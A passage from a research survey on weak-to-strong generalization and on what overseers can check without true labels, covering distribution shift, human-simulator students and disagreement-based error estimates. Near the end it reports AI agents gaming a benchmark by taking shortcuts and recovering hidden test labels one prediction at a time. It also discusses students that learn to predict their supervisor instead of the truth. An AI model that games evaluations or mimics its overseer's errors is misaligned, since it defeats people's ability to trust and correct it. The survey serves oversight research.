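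*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies reward models that add up scores for several tasks. For each task, pretraining gives the student a small subspace that contains the relevant direction, but not the direction itself. A teacher that specializes in one task labels inputs drawn mostly from that task's subspace. The number of training steps needed to find the direction grows as s^(3/2), where s is the subspace's dimension, and doesn't depend on the much larger dimension of the whole input.

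The theorem requires three quantities to each be at most about 1/√s, which is 10% for s = 100: the teacher's error, the teacher's misalignment with the true direction, and the share of inputs that come from other tasks. If the subspace were known, a developer could use unlabeled data to estimate s and the share of inputs from other tasks, but would need true labels to measure the teacher's error.

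The alignment the theorem guarantees for the student is no better than the teacher's, so the theorem doesn't show that the student beats its teacher on the teacher's own task. The student's advantage is that it keeps what it knows about the other tasks. Awano and Suzuki prove that standard fine-tuning can erase some of that knowledge. But their version of standard fine-tuning uses the true reward and draws inputs from the whole space, so the benefit may come from the choice of inputs rather than the weak labels. Their experiments use only synthetic data.

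### When the teacher learned from different data

Almost all of the experiments so far trained the teacher and the student on similar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the student's data differs from the teacher's. They trained AlexNet on ordinary ImageNet photos and had it label photos with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. The student, a linear classifier on the frozen features of DINO ViT-B/8 trained on those labels, did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19.

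The same two models were also used on three other image datasets, where the new data came from different cameras, hospitals or time periods. PGR in this table is calculated from the average accuracies.

| Dataset | Shift | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | None | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | Camera location | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 0.06 |
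| Camelyon17 (tissue) | Hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 0.03 |
| FMoW (satellite) | Time | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −0.01 |

The ceiling model here is a linear probe trained on true labels from the new data. It reaches 94.8% on iWildCam, so the frozen features represent the task very well, yet the student recovers only 3 of the 51 points available. Feature change can't explain this, because the features were frozen. The student could evidently learn the teacher's errors on unfamiliar images.

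The results for language models are less clear. On Amazon reviews, PGR was lower with new reviewers than with familiar ones, at 0.11 versus 0.31 for a pair of Llama models and 0.30 versus 0.53 for a pair of Qwen models. This was mainly because the gap between teacher and ceiling was wider for new reviewers, about 4 points compared with less than 2. The student's gain over the teacher was nearly the same for Llama (0.4 points with new reviewers and 0.5 with familiar ones) and larger with new reviewers for Qwen (1.4 and 0.9). In a test of preference training, a teacher trained on helpfulness gave a PGR of 0.22 on harmlessness, almost the same as the 0.23 from a teacher trained on harmlessness. The students in the shifted language experiments also had more training data, which may have hidden some of the harm from the shift.

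Shift also makes it harder to choose a teacher. Jeon and colleagues trained 20 teachers that differed only in their random seeds, and their accuracies varied much more on shifted data than on familiar data. A teacher's accuracy on the new data correlated strongly with its student's, so a developer should measure it there rather than rely on an old test score. When the new data has no true labels, the student may help identify the best teacher. Jeon and colleagues had a student learn how much weight to give each of three teachers, and it usually gave the most to the best one. Average PGR on the three shifted image datasets rose from 0.02 to 0.16.

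The choice of training method can also matter. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares two ways of training a student on the outputs of a small math expert. The student's score on science questions rose from 38.9 to 54.4 with the standard method and to 56.5 with the paper's own. Its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 26.3 to 25.9 with the standard method and rose to 27.0 with the paper's. The science gains are clear evidence of transfer, but the IFBench differences are small enough to be noise.

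### Misleading cues

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* concerns a narrower kind of shift. In photos of birds, water usually appears behind water birds, but a minority of examples break the pattern. Write a for the minority share in the teacher's labeled data, b for the share in the student's unlabeled data and t for the share in the test data. If the teacher and student represent the cue in unrelated ways and weak labels are plentiful, the gain is proportional to

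k + M[(t − a)² − (b − a)²]

Here k is the gain from filtering out ordinary noise, and M measures how sharply the teacher's features separate the majority from the minority. The term (b − a)² is the penalty for a mismatch between the two training sets. Suppose k = 1, M = 20, a = 0.4 and t = 0.5. If b is also 0.4, the expression is 1.2. If b is 0.1, it is −0.6 and the student does worse than its teacher, even though neither pretrained model has changed.

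Experiments tested this on four image datasets with up to ten pairs of models, training only the classification heads. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, adding minority examples to the student's data increased the gain. When the teacher was trained on the original, skewed data, the gain was positive if the student's data was equally skewed, but it shrank as the student's data became more balanced.

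Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about partly repaired the damage. The retraining used a loss that penalizes disagreement with a wrong label less severely, and it improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

Neither probe accuracy on the student's features nor Xue and colleagues' measure uses the data the teacher learned from, so neither would reveal the mismatch. A developer would have to compare the two datasets directly. For the bird photos, that means knowing the background and true species for a sample of photos from each dataset, which requires some true labels for the student's data.

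## What could an overseer check with such a forecast?

If an AI system works on problems that people can't judge, its overseer has no true labels for them. The overseer therefore can't compute PGR, probe accuracy, evidence scores or kernel alignment. The overseer can still compute the label-free measures and the misfit, and can use whatever experts can establish about a small sample of questions.

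Such a forecast can help an overseer choose among weak supervisors, decide which questions to send to an expert, and flag tasks where training on weak labels will probably fail. It can't show that a student's answers are correct.

### Decisions that a forecast can inform

If the weak supervisors are models, the overseer can rank them with Xue and colleagues' measure before collecting any labels. A few true labels can then improve the choice. Li and Cai study a linear student that learns from a weighted mix of m supervisors, with the weights chosen using n true labels. If the labels are +1 and −1 and unlabeled data is plentiful, the student's average squared error is at most (m − 1)/n above that of the best mix. This bound doesn't depend on how many features the student has, and with five supervisors and 400 labels it is 0.01.

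Choosing a supervisor by its own accuracy is less reliable when its errors follow patterns. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors fell evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they followed patterns. It is not yet known whether real supervisors behave this way.

Some training methods already score individual weak labels, and an overseer could use such scores to decide what to send to experts. The filter in *Trust Functions* learns from labeled data which of the teacher's labels to trust, then scores the teacher's labels on a dataset without true labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model can already answer a question, and uses weak labels only for questions the model probably can't answer. Both methods need some true labels, so on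 a new kind of task the overseer has to assume that the scores are still reliable.

An overseer can measure agreement between supervisors without true labels. *DC-W2S* (2026) scores each yes-or-no label for a step in biological reasoning partly by 1 minus the variance of the supervisors' votes. A four-to-one vote gives 0.84, and a unanimous vote gives 1.

Different supervisors often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language models judging 1,000 items were all correct on 290 and all wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9/(1 + 8 × 0.39)). An overseer who sent experts only the items on which the judges disagreed could miss many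 of those 51.

Flagging a task that is likely to fail is easier than confirming one that will succeed. On yes-or-no questions, whenever student and teacher disagree, exactly one of them is right. Therefore:

gain = d(2q − 1)

Here d is the share of questions on which the student and teacher disagree, and q is the share of those on which the student is right. The gain can't exceed d, which the overseer can measure without labels. If a linear student disagrees with its teacher on 2% of new questions, it can gain at most 2 points, which suggests that full fine-tuning may also gain little. A large d is much less informative, because the gain could be anywhere from −d to d.

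None of these checks guarantees that the student's answers are correct. Li and Cai's two indistinguishable cases show that an overseer sometimes can't even tell from unlabeled data whether the student beats its teacher. A correct forecast also describes only average performance, so a student with a PGR of 0.9 could still fail on the questions that matter most.

Errors become more serious if the overseer uses the student's judgments to train another model, because that training rewards any output the student wrongly rates highly. Burns and colleagues left open whether weak-to-strong students' judgments would stay reliable when used this way.

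### What 400 trusted labels buy

Suppose experts determine the answers to 400 randomly chosen questions, and the student gets 75% of them right. The standard error of that accuracy is √(0.75 × 0.25/400), or about 2.2 points. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points and the overseer knows both of their accuracies exactly, the standard error of PGR is 2.2/20, or about 0.11. A measured PGR of 0.5 then has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.71. A sample of this size would distinguish a student that recovers most of the gap from one that recovers almost none, but not a PGR of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

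In practice the overseer won't know the ceiling, but it can't be above 100%. If the teacher scores 65% and the student 75%, PGR is therefore at least 10/35, or about 0.29, before allowing for sampling error.

The gain doesn't depend on the ceiling, and the overseer can measure it more precisely by choosing the questions well. Suppose teacher and student disagree on 20% of questions, and the student is right on three quarters of those. The gain is 10 points, and its standard error depends on how the overseer spends the 400 labels:

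| Questions that the experts label | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|
| 200 random questions for the teacher and a different 200 for the student | 4.6 points |
| The same 400 random questions for both models | 2.2 points |
| 400 questions on which the two models disagree | 0.9 points |

The last option works because the overseer already knows how often the models disagree and needs experts only to estimate q. However, it gives no information about the questions on which the models agree, which include every mistake the student copied. The overseer still needs some random questions to estimate the student's accuracy.

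Random samples can also miss rare failures. If the student answers all 400 questions correctly, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 0.75%, or 7,500 mistakes in a million answers. If one question in a thousand is of a particular type, the sample has a 67% chance of containing no questions of that type.

The larger problem is that experts can't label a random sample of questions if many are too hard for them. The trusted labels will then come mostly from easier questions, and the student's performance on those may be a poor guide to its performance on the rest. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on the correct answers to easy chess puzzles. The models improved overall, but on hard puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

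### When the student learns to predict its supervisor

A student can fit a person's labels by working out what is true or by predicting what the person would say. Researchers call the second kind of student a human simulator. Both kinds give the same answers wherever the person is right, so the overseer can't tell them apart in those cases.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyze an idealized student that always finds the best policy for its goal, however its environment changes. They prove that every such student ends up simulating the evaluator if, during training, the evaluator makes mistakes that the student can learn.

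The risk remains even when the training feedback is perfect. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels code as correct or incorrect. The engineer may label all the training code accurately but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. A student that detects bugs and a student that predicts the engineer's verdicts both fit the training labels perfectly, so a training method with no bias toward one of them may produce either.

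Real students are far from this ideal. Weak models make many learnable mistakes, yet their students often outperform them. Fine-tuning also tends to favor whichever rule the pretrained model already represents more strongly. This is a reason to examine representations, but a good probe score doesn't show which rule the model represents more strongly.

Suppose the supervisor is right on 380 of the 400 trusted questions. A probe that predicts the supervisor's answers perfectly scores 95% against the true labels, and so does a probe that tracks the truth but makes unrelated mistakes on 5% of questions. They differ on the 20 questions the supervisor got wrong, where the first probe scores zero and the second scores about 95%. If the strong model represents people's opinions very clearly, the supervisor's errors are easy to learn, and the high overall score is falsely reassuring.

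The overseer should therefore grade the probe separately on the supervisor's known mistakes. Twenty are too few for a precise estimate, so collecting more mistakes would help, such as bugs that reviewers missed and users later found.

How a model stores different people's knowledge also matters. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers a model that can answer as either of two characters, Alice and Bob. The model might represent each character's knowledge only when that character is present, or it might represent both all the time. Alternatively, it might always represent either the truth or a typical person's views, and adjust its output to suit the context. If it represents a typical person's views, a probe could find a clear and stable signal that corresponds to those views.

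Burns and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2023. Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them and the training rewarded copying. With the confidence loss, a few students matched the true labels more often than the weak labels they were trained on. The researchers suggested that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

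They doubted that this would hold for future systems. Their students hadn't learned to imitate small language models during pretraining, whereas a model trained on a lot of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people say. Their test supports this concern. When they added the teacher's answer to each question, the confidence loss recovered only about 5% of the gap on average, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

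Burns and colleagues noted that the pretraining data probably covered many of their tasks, at least indirectly. Knowledge that people have never written down may be harder to elicit from a model. A forecast calibrated on tasks that people can do could therefore be too optimistic about tasks they can't.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

An overseer could also estimate the student's accuracy after training by comparing several models' answers. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained the same network twice on the same data, changing only the random choices made during training. The two versions' disagreement rate on unlabeled test data was a good estimate of their error.

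This happens because a large set of such networks is usually well calibrated. Suppose 80% of training runs answer yes to each of a group of yes-or-no questions. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. If the runs are calibrated, yes is correct on 80% of these questions, and the average run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. If yes is correct on only 60% of them, the disagreement is still 0.32 but the error is 0.44.

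*A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) points out that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an error estimate matters most. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels.

Weak labels create a more basic problem because both students can learn the same errors from them. Two students that copy their teacher perfectly never disagree, so this method would estimate their error as zero even if the teacher were wrong on 35% of questions. Disagreement can reveal only errors that vary between runs, so it would miss the errors of two human simulators, which would make the same mistakes.

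Training students on different teachers would help if the teachers made different mistakes. But Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after they adjusted for accuracy and compared only models from different developers.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) estimates models' accuracy on unfamiliar data from how their agreement on that data relates to their agreement on familiar data. The method gave better estimates for fine-tuned models than other label-free methods, but it also has limits, since it depends on how one constructs the set of models and needs true labels for the familiar data.

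Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, predicted a classifier's accuracy from how far the features of new images had shifted from those of the training images. The shift tracked accuracy closely on artificially altered images, with a rank correlation of −0.91. But on one set of real photos, their linear model predicted an accuracy of 79.8% when the actual accuracy was 93.4%.

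*Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data* (2023) used language models' confidence scores to predict their accuracy on new tasks. Its estimates were as good as testing on 40 labeled examples per task, although no method was reliable in every setting. For a student with 75% accuracy, 40 labels give a standard error of 6.8 points, or 0.34 in PGR if the weak-to-strong gap is 20 points. An estimate with that much error can help an overseer notice a serious failure but is too imprecise for most comparisons between students.

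No published study seems to have tested whether disagreement between students predicts their error or PGR in weak-to-strong training. The closest work, *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026), uses small language models to score the answers of much larger ones. To score model A's answer, a small "expert" model estimates the probability of model B's answer before and after seeing A's. A's score is the increase in log probability. For example, if seeing A's answer raises the probability of B's from 0.2 to 0.4, A scores log 2, or 0.69.

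Scores from an expert with 135 million parameters were good enough to restore most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning. The method also resisted deception better as the size gap grew, including when the larger model was over 100 times the expert's size. By contrast, language models that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

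This is strong evidence that a weak model can help detect deception, but the method doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers, meaning answers that report what the model believes, are an equilibrium if the models share prior beliefs, and approximately an equilibrium if the pool of models is large and diverse. If every model holds the same false belief, each one's answer helps predict the others', and the false answer can score well. The scores also only rank models against each other, so an overseer can't convert them into an accuracy or a PGR.

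### A fair test

A forecast needs testing on new tasks, because in Wen and colleagues' automated research, the methods that AI agents developed on chat carried over to math much better than to coding. Even these results may be better than an overseer without true labels could achieve, since Wen and colleagues allowed the methods' numerical settings to be retuned for each new dataset.

The agents also found shortcuts that had nothing to do with weak supervision. On math problems, for example, one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose the most common answer. Some shortcuts also worked on separate test sets of harder problems from the same field, so those tests didn't expose them. The agents also recovered individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the agents were allowed about ten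 submissions over hundreds of hours of research.

A forecasting formula can fail in similar ways if researchers adjust it until it matches PGRs they already know. To prevent this, they should fix every setting, including the layer and the amount of regularization, and publish the forecasts before training any students. This would rule out the kind of tuning that Xue and colleagues did for each dataset.

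The test should also hold out whole families of tasks. Researchers could develop a formula on sentiment and ethics questions, then test it on chess, code and reward modeling. Burns and colleagues held out their largest model and about half of their language tasks while developing their training methods. Holding out whole families is stricter than holding out individual tasks because two sentiment datasets may share the same shortcut.

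Some test cases should compare sets of weak labels that are equally accurate but contain different kinds of errors, because Burns and colleagues found that PGR varied widely between such sets. Teacher accuracy alone can't predict those differences, so these cases would show whether a forecast predicts anything that teacher accuracy doesn't.

Across all the test cases, the forecast should have to beat two baselines, teacher accuracy and the accuracy gap between the teacher and the untrained student. Controlling for that gap greatly weakened the correlation that Goel and colleagues found between model similarity and improvement.

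Finally, researchers should count how often a confident forecast is wrong. A high correlation across tasks can hide a few serious failures. The most serious for an overseer is a confident prediction of a gain on a task where the student ends up worse than its teacher. If a method makes 30 such predictions and all are right, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% upper confidence limit. Showing that the rate is below 5% with the same confidence would take 59 correct predictions in a row on independent tasks. Burns and colleagues' 22 language datasets would be too few, even if all were independent.
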